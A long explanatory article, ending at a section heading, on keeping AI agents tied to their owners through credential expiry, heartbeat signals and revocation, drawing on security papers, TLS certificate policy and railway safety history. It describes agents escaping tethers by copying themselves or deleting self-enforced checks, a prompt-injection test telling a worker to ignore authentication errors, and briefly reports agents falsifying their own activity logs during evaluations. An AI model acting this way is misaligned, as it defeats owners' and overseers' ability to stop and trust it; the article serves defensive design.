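# Keeping AI agents tied to their owners by expiry, heartbeat and revocation

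## Owners, agents and the ties between them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, code or payments. Its owner is the person, firm or team within a firm that starts it and answers for what it does. The technical literature usually calls the owner the principal. Owners die, go bankrupt, change jobs or lose interest, and none of this stops the agent by itself. Bucci, Caballero and Karp point out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that the agent goes on acting under the last valid permission it received. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the underlying property "authority persistence", meaning that the agent keeps its credentials, or its permission to act, after the interaction that gave rise to them.

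Both ordinary software and AI agents can outlive their owners. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, by Kalyanasundaram, contrasts a forgotten backup script, which does the same thing every night, with an agent, which may attempt very different actions from one run to the next. That variability is why agents need tethers. A tether is any arrangement that stops an agent from acting once its owner stops authorising it. The three basic ways to build one are expiry, heartbeat and revocation, and each relies on a check made at some moment. How hard the tether is to remove depends largely on whether that check runs in the agent's own software or in a service the agent cannot do without.

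### What an agent consists of

Take a hobbyist who sells used camera lenses and builds an agent to answer buyers' email and pay for postage. It has five parts.

- A model. The hobbyist does not possess its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The agent sends text over the internet to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, pays by the call, and gets back the next action to take.
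- A surrounding program, which calls the model, carries out the chosen action and stores instructions and memory.
- Credentials, meaning digital proofs that let the agent use a service. This agent has a key for the model company, a token for the hobbyist's mailbox and a private key for a wallet.
- A machine to run on, in this case a cheap rented server.
- Money: a bank card on file with the server company and the model company, and a small cryptocurrency wallet that the agent spends from directly.

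Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat an agent's identity record, memory and code as the part that lasts, and its model, host and chat accounts as replaceable. In their trials, one installed agent kept its memory and its record of past tasks when it moved to a new host, switched from Codex to Claude, and changed chat services. Zhao and Zhao supervised these moves, so the trials do not show an agent making them alone. They do mean that removing a replaceable part stops an agent only until somebody supplies another.

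The hobbyist can withdraw the parts that other companies continue to supply. The mail provider can void the token, the server company can end the rental, the model company can close the account, and the bank can cancel the card. But the hobbyist can empty the wallet only while holding a copy of the wallet's private key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents whose keys are generated and held in a sealed hardware enclave, so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them.

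Files are even harder to revoke, because deleting the program from the rented server doesn't affect copies on other machines. The same is true of the weights of an open-weight model, one whose maker has published its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The maker of a closed model can refuse an agent's next call, but an agent can use a copy of an open-weight model without calling its maker at all.

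### Time, silence or an act

Expiry means that an agent's authority ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Whoever checks the authority needs only a clock, so expiry works even if nobody notices that the owner has gone. If a credential lasts 24 hours and only the owner can renew it, an owner who dies a minute after renewing leaves the agent with almost a full day of authority. The exposure window is the longest time an agent can keep its authority after its owner stops or disappears.

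The most important condition is that only the owner can renew the credential. Many credentials renew automatically. Google lets a program hold a short-lived access token and a refresh token, and the program uses the refresh token to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, with no person involved. According to a draft from the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, refreshing neither grants nor renews authorisation, and only yields new tokens within an existing authorisation. So an access token that expires every hour may not tie the agent to its owner at all.

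A heartbeat is a signal sent at short intervals, and the agent loses its authority when the signal stops. Something has to monitor the signal, and someone has to decide beforehand how long a gap to allow. With one signal a minute and three misses tolerated, the exposure window is about three minutes. A missing signal is ambiguous, because a broken network connection or a holiday can produce the same silence as the owner's death. Bucci and colleagues want systems to treat a missing signal as information in its own right, and they grade the owner's condition in five steps: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. When the owner is unresponsive, they would pass authority to a person the owner had named in advance rather than simply stop the agent. This seems right for an agent that pays a hospital patient's rent, but somebody trustworthy has to judge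 which step the owner has reached, and Bucci and colleagues leave open who that should be.

Revocation explicitly withdraws authority before it would have expired. It can be the fastest of the three mechanisms, but it is the only one that fails completely if nobody acts. Somebody must know the agent exists, want it stopped and be entitled to stop it. The revocation must then reach the service that checks the agent's authority before the agent's next request does. Bucci and colleagues accept that this race is unavoidable. They add that revocation suits clear institutional events but works badly when the person entitled to revoke can no longer do so. If an owner dies without telling anyone about the agent, revocation alone sets no upper limit on the exposure window.

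### Three ways of losing an owner

Abandonment is the loss of an owner through neglect, death, insolvency or forgetting, without any intent to free the agent. It leaves an orphaned agent, which keeps running with no owner attending to it. Companies routinely create the conditions for this by running agents under service accounts (logins made for machines) that have no designated owner, no expiry and no link to a responsible party, a practice Kalyanasundaram describes. Some agents never had an owner on record. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call these shadow agents. Somebody set them up with a shared key or a borrowed login, nobody registered them, and the services they call may receive only a generic key.

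Detachment is the deliberate removal of a tether by the owner or anyone else who controls the agent's software. The hobbyist might do it out of irritation with a timer that keeps shutting the agent down. A thief who copies the server's disk might also do it.

In an escape, the agent itself removes the tether or gets out of its reach, for example by copying itself to a machine its owner does not control. The extreme case is a self-sovereign agent, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines as a system that earns the money it needs to run and moves between hosts without continuing human involvement.

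How strong the tether must be in each case depends on who is trying to defeat it. Under abandonment, a simple timer inside the program is enough, because the only person who could delete it has stopped paying attention. Under detachment, a person with full access to the code is trying to defeat the timer. Under escape, the agent itself is trying to defeat it, if it can edit its own program.

### Where the check runs

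Suppose the hobbyist adds a few lines of code that make the program quit if the owner has not logged in for thirty days. This is a self-enforced check, meaning that it runs inside the agent's own software, and whoever controls that software can easily delete it.

Security engineers have long recognized that relying on such a check is a mistake. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a widely used list of software weaknesses, describes a server that relies on the user's program to protect it. In its example, the server accepts one command to log in and another to change an address. The user's program sends the second only after the first has succeeded, but the server never verifies that the user has logged in. An attacker deletes the login command from the program and sends the address change directly. MITRE recommends repeating on the server every check that the user's program makes.

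For an agent, the equivalent of the server is a verifier, the service that checks a credential before it lets the agent act. The mail provider is one example. If it refuses a token, deleting code on the hobbyist's server does not get around the refusal. The check is outside-enforced, meaning that it runs on a machine that the hobbyist, the thief and the agent do not control. Surapani and colleagues reach the same design for a different reason. They regard language models as unreliable judges of their own permissions, so a model's choice of action should count as a request that something else grants or denies.

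In Zhao and Zhao's system, the software advances a counter each time the agent moves to a new host, and rejects work from any process that still carries the old number. This prevents two well-behaved copies from both acting as the agent. But the counter is kept in the agent's own software, and Slack and Telegram do not check it. Zhao and Zhao say that their scheme does not cover a detached or malicious copy with working credentials, and that stopping one requires revocation, fencing by the service provider, or an external authority.

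Outside enforcement constrains an agent only to the extent that the agent needs that particular verifier. If another mail provider, host or model would do as well, a refusal only inconveniences the agent.

Self-enforced checks are still useful. According to MITRE, checks on the user's side catch honest errors and help to expose tampering, since a request the program should have blocked is a sign that someone has altered the program. A timer in the agent's code is easy to add, and it may be enough when an owner has simply abandoned the agent.

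Wherever the check runs, its designer has to decide what the system does when the check can't be completed, for example because the network is down. It can refuse to proceed (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). Bucci and colleagues report that most systems fail open. They argue for failing closed by default, with exceptions that someone has to justify, such as emergency access or cases where stopping does more damage than continuing. If the hobbyist's program fails open when it can't get confirmation from a remote server that it is still authorised, someone can detach the agent from its owner by blocking the connection, without editing the code. If it fails closed, every outage stops the agent, even when nothing has happened to its owner.

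### The hobbyist walks away

Now let the hobbyist lose interest on 1 January, without switching anything off and without ever having added the thirty-day timer.

At first, probably nothing happens. The bank card still works, so the server company keeps charging it. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* describes a system in which customers buy credits in advance and automatic top-up is on by default when they set up the account. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes automatic top-up as an option. With it on, the agent can keep answering buyers as long as the card works. If the card expires at the end of March, for example, the agent's parts then fail one by one.

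- The model stops when the credits run out. The next top-up fails and OpenAI emails the hobbyist, who is not reading. A balance of $20 at a dollar a day lasts until about 20 April. The cut-off is slightly late, since OpenAI warns that access may continue for a while after the balance reaches zero. Had the agent used the model only rarely, unspent credits would have expired one year after purchase, at either company. That limit is a commercial choice: DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* describes a prepaid balance for model use and hosted agents that never expires.
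- The server stops some time later, on a date nobody can give in advance. According to DigitalOcean's *Late Payments*, the company tries the card on the first of the month, and if that fails it blocks new machines and lets existing ones run. Later it powers them down, and after that it may delete them. It publishes no timetable. Hetzner's *Payment Overview* (2025) allows ten days for payment, followed by reminders, and then the company decides case by case whether to lock or cancel. In the meantime the program may well be running with no model to choose its actions.
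- The email token stops about six months after its last use. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) gives that as one of Google's grounds for voiding a refresh token. The clock measures use by the agent, though, and the owner's presence does not come into it, so while the agent was checking mail every day the six months never began to run.
- The wallet does not stop. Hu and Fangting wrote their paper as speculative design, around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but this part of the premise is simply how blockchains work: no key expires, and the network cannot distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. The money sits there for anyone who has the key. It will not rescue the server at Hetzner, which does not accept cryptocurrency.

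Outside companies enforce every check on this list, so deleting code would not defeat any of them. But the companies look at whether somebody has paid or whether the token is in use, and they don't check on the hobbyist. A working card can keep the payments going for years.

There is one accidental exception. If the hobbyist registered the agent with Google as a project still in "testing", its refresh token for mail expires after seven days, and a person has to log in and consent again every week. This would have cut off the agent's access to the mailbox by 8 January at the latest. The rule is meant to limit unfinished apps, and a developer who tires of logging in can avoid it by moving the project out of testing.

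The hobbyist could instead replace the paid model with an open-weight one and run both the model and the program on a home computer. This has become ordinary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier, though it cautions that small open models often do better on benchmarks than in real use. When open-weight models of any size are counted, Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes desktops and laptops that manufacturers now sell for this purpose. If the hobbyist walks away from this setup, the list changes.

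- The model does not stop. It is a file on a disk, with no account behind it and no balance to run down.
- The machine stops when the hardware fails, when someone unplugs it, or when the electricity is cut off. A hobbyist who has lost interest in the agent but still lives in the house goes on paying for the power without thinking about it. If only the broadband lapses, the agent keeps running but can reach nobody.
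- The email token works exactly as before, because Google still does the checking. With the agent using it daily, it lasts until someone withdraws access or changes the account password. A password change voids both kinds of token, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, except that a mail session already open can continue until its access token runs out, usually within an hour.
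- The wallet is as permanent as it was. It also matters more, since the agent no longer has a model bill or a server bill to pay and the balance can go entirely on what the agent does.

The expired bank card stopped the first agent within weeks, but it doesn't affect the second unless the household bills depend on it. The model company and the server company can no longer stop the agent by refusing service. Google can still close the mailbox, but only if somebody asks, and the agent could then still read the public web and spend what is in the wallet. A thirty-day timer, which the hobbyist never wrote, would have stopped both versions on 31 January. On the home computer, nothing else would have stopped the agent without someone taking action, though anyone with access to the machine could have removed the timer.

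## Credentials that expire unless renewed

The hobbyist's access tokens expire every hour, but they do not tie the agent to its owner because the program renews them itself. Other credentials differ in how long they last and in who or what can renew them.

### From issue to lapse

OAuth, the standard behind Google's tokens, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. For the hobbyist's mailbox it works like this:

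1. The hobbyist logs in to Google and consents, and Google issues an access token and a refresh token.
2. The program attaches the access token to every request it sends to the mailbox.
3. The mail service, as verifier, compares the token's expiry time with its own clock and refuses the request if the time has passed.
4. The program keeps renewing the access token until Google stops accepting the refresh token. The agent then loses the mailbox when its last access token runs out.

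Setting back the clock on the agent's machine doesn't extend a credential's life, because the verifier checks the expiry time against its own clock. Many tokens also include the expiry time in the text the issuer signs, so editing it invalidates the signature.

A company can give each program running in its own data centres a short-lived identity, so nobody has to store a permanent password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes SPIFFE, a standard format for such identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. SPIRE uses information about the company's machines to confirm which program is requesting an identity, then issues a signed identity document and replaces it automatically. This method requires knowledge and control of the machines, so an outside mail service cannot rely on it. The document also identifies only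 the program, and as Surapani and colleagues point out, the service still has to determine which person the program is acting for.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes a 5-minute lifetime for a token that covers a single task, compared with the 15 minutes it treats as standard for an OAuth token. An agent with a longer task can renew the token a limited number of times, but never with wider permissions. If the limit were eleven renewals, the agent's authority would end after an hour.

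Credentials expire so that a thief has less time to use a stolen one. Artis imagines 100 agents that each complete 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, with a new 15-minute token for each task, and calculates that the tokens stay valid for a combined 21,666 hours a day after the work is done. An agent doing one task at a time could complete only 720 a day, which would reduce the total to about 15,600 hours, but either way each token remains valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. South adds that time is a poor limit for agents that work fast. An agent managing an advertising budget could turn one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. South therefore suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows.

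### How long an agent outlasts its owner

Suppose only the owner can renew an agent's authority, and does so every *T* days, just before it expires. If the owner is equally likely to disappear at any point between renewals, the agent keeps its authority for another *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most. With renewal every 90 days, an orphaned agent stays active for 45 days on average.

Shorter periods cost more approvals. The table assumes a company with 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 lose their owners each year.

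| Approval lasts | Average time an orphaned agent stays active | Approvals per year | Orphaned agents active at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 521,000 | 10 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 122,000 | 41 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 40,600 | 123 |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 10,000 | 500 |

Halving the average exposure doubles the number of approvals, and no choice of *T* avoids this.

Sensible owners renew early. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises website operators, whose certificates also expire, to renew about two thirds of the way through the lifetime. An owner who did this with a 90-day approval would renew on day 60, so the agent would always have between 30 and 90 days left. The average time left rises from 45 days to 60, and the company now needs about 61,000 approvals a year. Renewing after a fraction *f* of a lifetime *T* leaves an average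 of *T*(1 − *f*/2). Early renewal prevents accidental outages, but it lengthens the average time an orphaned agent stays active.

Using short-lived tokens under a long-lived approval hardly changes these figures. If the agent fetches a one-hour token just before a 90-day approval lapses, its authority can last 90 days and one hour. The exposure window depends on the longest gap between actions that only the owner can perform.

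### Renewal without an owner

Credentials are often renewed without any action by the owner. *Atlas* (2026) describes a system for household and industrial devices in which software checks the device's certificate during its routine contact with the manufacturer and requests a new one 30 days before the old one expires. Renewal could therefore continue for years after the owner's death.

Automatic renewal still helps against theft if the thief has copied the credential but not the means of renewing it. The *Atlas* design weakens this protection because each new certificate uses the same cryptographic key as the last. Certificates are not secret, so a thief who had copied the private key could use it with the new certificate too. *Atlas* therefore depends on the private key never leaving the device.

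Automatic renewal can detect an absent owner only if it checks something that changes when the owner leaves.

### The web's move to short lifetimes

When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a TLS certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority, which is a company or non-profit, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser acts as the verifier and warns the visitor if the certificate has expired.

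The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, once allowed certificates to last five years. By 2025 the limit was 398 days. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple proposed, reduces it to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted for it, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, explains the 47 days as a 31-day month, 15 days for half a month, and one spare day.

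Apple's main argument was that a certificate records facts as they stand on the day of issue, and those facts then change, as when a domain changes hands or an outsider gets hold of a key. According to the ballot text, revocation is too unreliable to correct this, whereas the enforcement of expiry dates is "incredibly reliable". Browser makers can also enforce the new limits themselves. Stanford University IT warns users that most major browsers already flag, or soon will flag, sites whose certificates break the 200-day rule.

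The ballot also shortens the time for which a certificate authority may reuse an earlier proof that the applicant controls the domain. Before March 2026 the limit was 398 days, so a certificate could remain valid for up to 796 days after anyone last checked. In 2029 the reuse limit falls to 10 days and the total to 57. Similarly, an agent's five-minute token is little evidence of what the owner wants now if the issuer relies on consent given two years ago.

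In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) estimated that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90 would reduce the time outsiders hold valid keys to other people's domains by 75%. That is close to the 77% cut in the lifetime itself. The number of such certificates would fall less, by between 1% and 56%, according to figures Ma (2024) presented to the Forum. Shorter lifetimes end each exposure sooner, but a domain can still change hands the day after its certificate is issued.

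Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has gone further than the rules require: since January 2026 it has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives two reasons: more frequent checks of who controls the domain, and less reliance on revocation. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. It will cut the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later. Very short lifetimes have had little testing so far, and Feisty Duck's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* treats it as an open question whether they will cause more outages.

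### What automation did to the tie

Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automation while still letting people renew by hand. It now advises against renewing by hand. Davidson, whose employer DigiCert sells automation tools, expects even the 100-day limit to make manual work impractical. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained in the vote, objected that sites that fail to automate might give up encryption altogether. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA reasoned that browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate.

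The web shortened certificate lifetimes largely by automating renewal, so a current certificate is now weak evidence that anyone is looking after the site. As early as 2016, *No domain left behind* found that over 70% of domain names were still having their certificates renewed without a gap a year after their first 90-day certificate from Let's Encrypt, mostly at large hosting companies that handled renewal for their customers.

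The automatic process does still test for control of the domain. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Managed TLS Under Migration*, tested this on four hosting platforms by pointing test domains at each one, waiting for it to obtain a certificate, and then moving the domains elsewhere. All four kept presenting the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it. But none obtained a new one, because a platform that no longer receives a domain's traffic cannot pass the check. Each platform's authority therefore ended at expiry, without anyone having to act.

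If a customer dies, the platform keeps renewing the certificate because the domain still points at the platform. Renewals stop only when the domain registration expires or someone changes the settings, so the certificate, like the hobbyist's server, depends on a payment.

Let's Encrypt is now making renewal easier. Frank (2026), in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, describes a method in which the domain's owner publishes a single standing permission, and software uses it for every later renewal. By default the permission never expires. Owners can add an end date, and Frank advises those who do to set up reminders. The CA/Browser Forum approved the method unanimously in October 2025, six months after voting to limit certificates to 47 days. The two decisions are compatible as protection against theft, but the combination would not work as a tether for agents unless the owner had set an end date.

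### When nothing expires

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) reports how often a link to a domain name remains in place after the owner no longer holds the name. TLS certificates expire, and among those for newly created domains, 2.7% were out of date in this way. The rates were higher in two systems that check the domain only once: 24% in a blockchain directory that links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, and 15% in Maven Central, a public library of Java software.

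The comparison is rough, because many of the outdated certificates belonged to very short-lived domains, a pattern that suggests abuse, while the links in the blockchain directory mostly went stale through neglect. Still, certificates expire on their own, whereas nothing had ever cleared an outdated link from the directory. Revocation contributed little, since issuers had revoked only 4.3% of the outdated certificates. A newer version of the directory checks the domain every time someone uses a link, so by design it has no outdated links.

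Old links matter because someone else can take them over. Anyone who registers a lapsed domain can claim the right to publish under its name in Maven Central, and can then release updates to software that people already trust. Valapu and colleagues found 214 names with new activity after their domains were re-registered, but did not show that each case was an attack.

The hobbyist's key for the model company is also a static key. Such keys usually have no expiry date, and anyone who holds one can use it. Surapani and colleagues describe their withdrawal as manual and irregular. A key with no expiry date that leaked in 2020 still works if nobody has withdrawn it. An expiry date at least limits the damage from a leak. In *Private key leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) match leaked private keys to web certificates and estimate the maximum number of exposed certificates by assuming that each one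 stays usable until its expiry date, which static keys usually lack.

### When a person has to approve

Requiring a person to renew a credential restores the agent's tie to its owner, but only if the person considers each renewal. South warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. South doesn't measure this effect, and the warning concerns requests to approve single actions, which agents can produce by the thousand. Renewals are rarer, but if 50 managers shared the 40,600 approvals in the table, each would still handle about 800 a year, or three every working day.

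Managers also have more incentive to approve a renewal than to refuse it. Wrongly refusing one may break something that colleagues notice within the hour, but a manager who renews an agent nobody needs will probably never hear about it. Companies' existing reviews, in which managers periodically confirm that accounts should keep their access, have the same bias. It would be useful to measure how often reviewers refuse and how many of the accounts they approve turn out to be unneeded.

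Even when an owner approves renewals by habit, the approvals stop if the owner dies or, in the case of a company, ceases to exist. The *T*/2 calculation therefore still holds in those cases, as long as nobody else can approve on the owner's behalf. It fails when the owner is still there but has stopped caring, because the agent can run indefinitely if the owner approves every request unread. An owner who finds the requests annoying may also hand them to another program, which makes renewal automatic again.

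In Artis's design, a cap on renewals stops a single task from running forever, but a coordinating program requests the credential for the next task. If that program has no owner, it can keep starting new tasks.

### A register of agents with expiry dates

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent register, partly because companies in surveys had found agents that nobody had approved. It describes an agent as something that keeps its owner's instruction but not the owner's reason for giving it.

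Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's own words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what the agent does, since agents can falsify their own activity logs, as agents that OpenAI was evaluating did in July 2026.

The written purpose may be the most useful entry when deciding whether to renew a credential. A manager who reads "answer buyers until the spring stock has sold" in November has a reason to refuse, which an account number alone would not provide.

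Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the register to a power of attorney, which names a person, sets limits and can be revoked, and to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it. They offer these as illustrations, not as evidence that the register would work. Their example of a sunset clause gives only mixed support for the idea. It covered surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

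The proposal leaves open what would stop the agent on the expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss who should hold the power to stop an AI system, and explicitly assume that reliable shutdown exists. If the register is only a list, an expired entry is a reminder that someone may ignore. For the register to enforce expiry, the service that issues credentials has to check it and refuse new tokens to any agent whose entry has lapsed.

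Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the identity that shows which program is asking from the authority to act, which the issuer grants only after checking the user, the policy and the request. The issuer could check the register at the same time. Five-minute tokens would then renew automatically while the entry was current, and only the named owner could extend the entry, for example every 90 days. A stolen token would soon expire, and the agent could outlast its owner by at most 90 days and five minutes.

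Surapani and colleagues would also require a new approval when an agent gains a tool or an existing tool changes. If an owner approved an agent to read a calendar and it later gained the ability to make payments, it would need a new approval then, not at the next renewal date. But they warn that burdensome procedures lead people to create agents outside the system, much as TWCA feared that websites would abandon encryption. Registering an agent therefore has to be easier than borrowing a colleague's static key.

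One way to check whether the approvals mean anything is to count the renewals in the register that owners refused or narrowed. This applies a test that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for decisions in general, which is to count how many changed after someone challenged them. If a company reported 40,000 renewals and no refusals, owners were probably approving them out of habit.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The proposal is also easiest to carry out inside an organisation that issues its own agents' credentials. For the hobbyist's open-weight agent at home, a lapsed entry could at most close the mailbox, and only if Google required an entry.

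## Heartbeats: authority that lasts only while a signal arrives

No owner can approve an agent every few seconds, so renewal by a person can't stop an agent quickly. A heartbeat can, because a program sends the signal automatically and the agent loses its authority when the signal stops arriving. Railways and computer networks used heartbeats long before AI agents existed, and the railway version also shows how a signal can continue when nobody is paying attention.

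### The driver's pedal

A dead man's control stops a train when the driver is no longer operating the control. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver had to hold a foot pedal in its middle position or keep a handle twisted. If the driver did neither, the train cut power and applied the emergency brakes.

On 31 January 2003 a Tangara train accelerated out of Waterfall station at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, *Waterfall*, found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated, but the dead man's control did not stop the train. The driver weighed about 118 kg. In later tests, volunteers of the same build pretended to be unconscious, and the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in place. An instructor had reported this problem in 1988.

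Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them.

Other trains had a vigilance control. If the driver goes a set time without performing certain driving tasks or acknowledging the system, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then brakes. A study for the official inquiry concluded that such a control would have prevented the Waterfall accident. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest vigilance control completed its cycle.

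### Orphans and leases

Computer scientists encountered the problem of orphans when programs began to call on other machines. In *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson (1981) considers a program that calls a procedure on a second machine, which then calls one on a third. If the first machine crashes, the other two keep working for a caller that no longer exists. Nelson calls this leftover work an orphan and describes several remedies.

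- Extermination: after restarting, the crashed machine tells every machine it had called to kill the orphaned work, and those machines pass the order on. This fails if one of them is down or unreachable.
- Expiration: every call carries a time limit, and any further work started on its behalf inherits the same limit. Each machine kills overdue work by its own clock, without exchanging messages. If the limit is too short, healthy work dies too.
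- Reincarnation: a machine announces a new era, and every machine that hears of it drops all the work it is doing for others. In a gentler version, each machine first checks whether its callers are still there and drops only the work of those that don't answer.

Nelson also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Butler Lampson that is close to a heartbeat. Work gets a short deadline, and when it passes, the machine doing the work requests more time from its caller. The request travels up the chain to the program that started the work. If a machine along the way has crashed, no extension comes and the work ends. Nelson had not implemented any of the orphan remedies.

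*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied time limits to shared files. When a workstation keeps a copy of a file, that copy must stay current, so the file server doesn't change the file without the workstation's approval. Without a time limit, a crashed workstation would block changes forever. A lease sets that limit, so with a ten-second lease the server waits at most about ten seconds for a crashed workstation.

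Using data from a working system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a lease of only ten seconds would cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what checking on every read requires. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended.

They also noticed that if a workstation renews its leases before they run out, it keeps renewing them even when nobody is using the files. For a file server this only wastes some traffic, but a tether that renews itself this way no longer depends on the owner.

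### From a parent's signal to a child's access

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adapts heartbeats to agents that start other agents. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, imagines a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents with permission to change a company's software. The coding agent then starts producing patches with security flaws, and its operator shuts it down. The sub-agents still hold tokens that last an hour, so they keep installing the flawed code.

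The scheme makes each sub-agent (the child) depend on recent signals from the agent that started it (the parent).

1. The parent derives the keys. From its own private key it computes a separate pair of keys for heartbeats, and a private key for each child based on the child's name. Bitcoin wallets use the same method to generate many keys from one. The child's credential includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key combined with the child's name.
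2. The parent signs a heartbeat. It divides time into numbered periods of, say, ten seconds. In each period it hashes the period's number together with its public heartbeat key, signs the result and sends it to its children. The whole message takes about 168 bytes.
3. The child proves its authority. When it wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat, and returns the signature, the heartbeat and its credential.
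4. The service, as verifier, makes four checks. By its own clock, the heartbeat must be recent enough. The parent's signature on the heartbeat must be valid. The fingerprint in the credential must match this parent and this child. The child's signature must also be valid, and cover the random number the service has just sent.

The service needs the parent's public heartbeat key beforehand, but it can make the checks without contacting the parent or a central server. Once the parent stops sending heartbeats, the child's last one becomes too old and the service refuses it, so nobody has to send an order to stop. The scheme fails closed, which means children also lose access if the network loses a healthy parent's heartbeats.

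### Where the 41 seconds come from

Δ*h* is the length of a period, *W*max is the maximum age of a heartbeat the service accepts, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With Δ*h* = 10 s and *W*max = 30 s, the service accepts a heartbeat during the period in which the parent signed it and the next three.

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops immediately. The service accepts that heartbeat until its own clock reaches 12:00:40. If its clock is one second slow, the true time is then 12:00:41. In general, the exposure window *W* satisfies

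*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 s.

The extra Δ*h* arises because a heartbeat carries only the number of its period, not the exact second. Ignoring clock error, children keep their authority for about 31 seconds if their parent stops at 12:00:09, and for the full 40 if it stops at 12:00:00.

The 41 seconds begin when the parent stops. Deochake assumes that another person or system detects the fault and shuts the parent down. If that takes an hour, the children can do damage for an hour and 41 seconds.

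### What the tests measured

Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single workstation. Some tests simulated a network, and others used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to run agents that edited files, queried databases and issued commands in a sandbox.

With a heartbeat every ten seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the measured exposure window was 39.2 s, just inside the 40 s that the formula gives for accurate clocks. A one-hour token can remain valid for 3,600 s after shutdown, so Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement. The improvement would be only 7.5-fold over a five-minute token like the one Artis proposes. But a child that relies on five-minute tokens must contact the issuer regularly, whereas heartbeats can reach it by any route.

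In another test, Deochake killed the program directing five workers while they were making continuous tool calls. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 s that the test lasted, and the tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 s and none afterwards. The heartbeat settings allowed calls to continue for up to 20 s.

The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the whole benefit came from stopping them sooner. At the ten-second setting that Deochake recommends, the same workers could make about 160 calls in the 40 seconds after a shutdown, which is still enough to delete a lot of files. With one-hour tokens, they could make about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

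To see whether a shutdown would spread, Deochake built a group of 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, all 48 others lost access within 16 s, against a limit of 20 s. Deochake's verification procedure checks only one parent's heartbeat. If a coordinator keeps running after the root has stopped, it can keep signing heartbeats for its workers, so the service has to check every level above the worker. Deochake does say that the number of signatures to check grows with the group's depth.

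Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads. The injected text told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep making calls. When the only defence was guardrails, which filter the model's input and output, the worker made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it tried 10 calls after its authority had lapsed, and all of them failed.

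This is good evidence that an attacker can't get round the check just by persuading the model. However, the attacker in this test changed only the model's instructions, and Deochake's integration with agent frameworks puts the check in code wrapped around each tool call. Unless the service receiving the call also makes the check, only the agent's own software enforces it.

### False cut-offs

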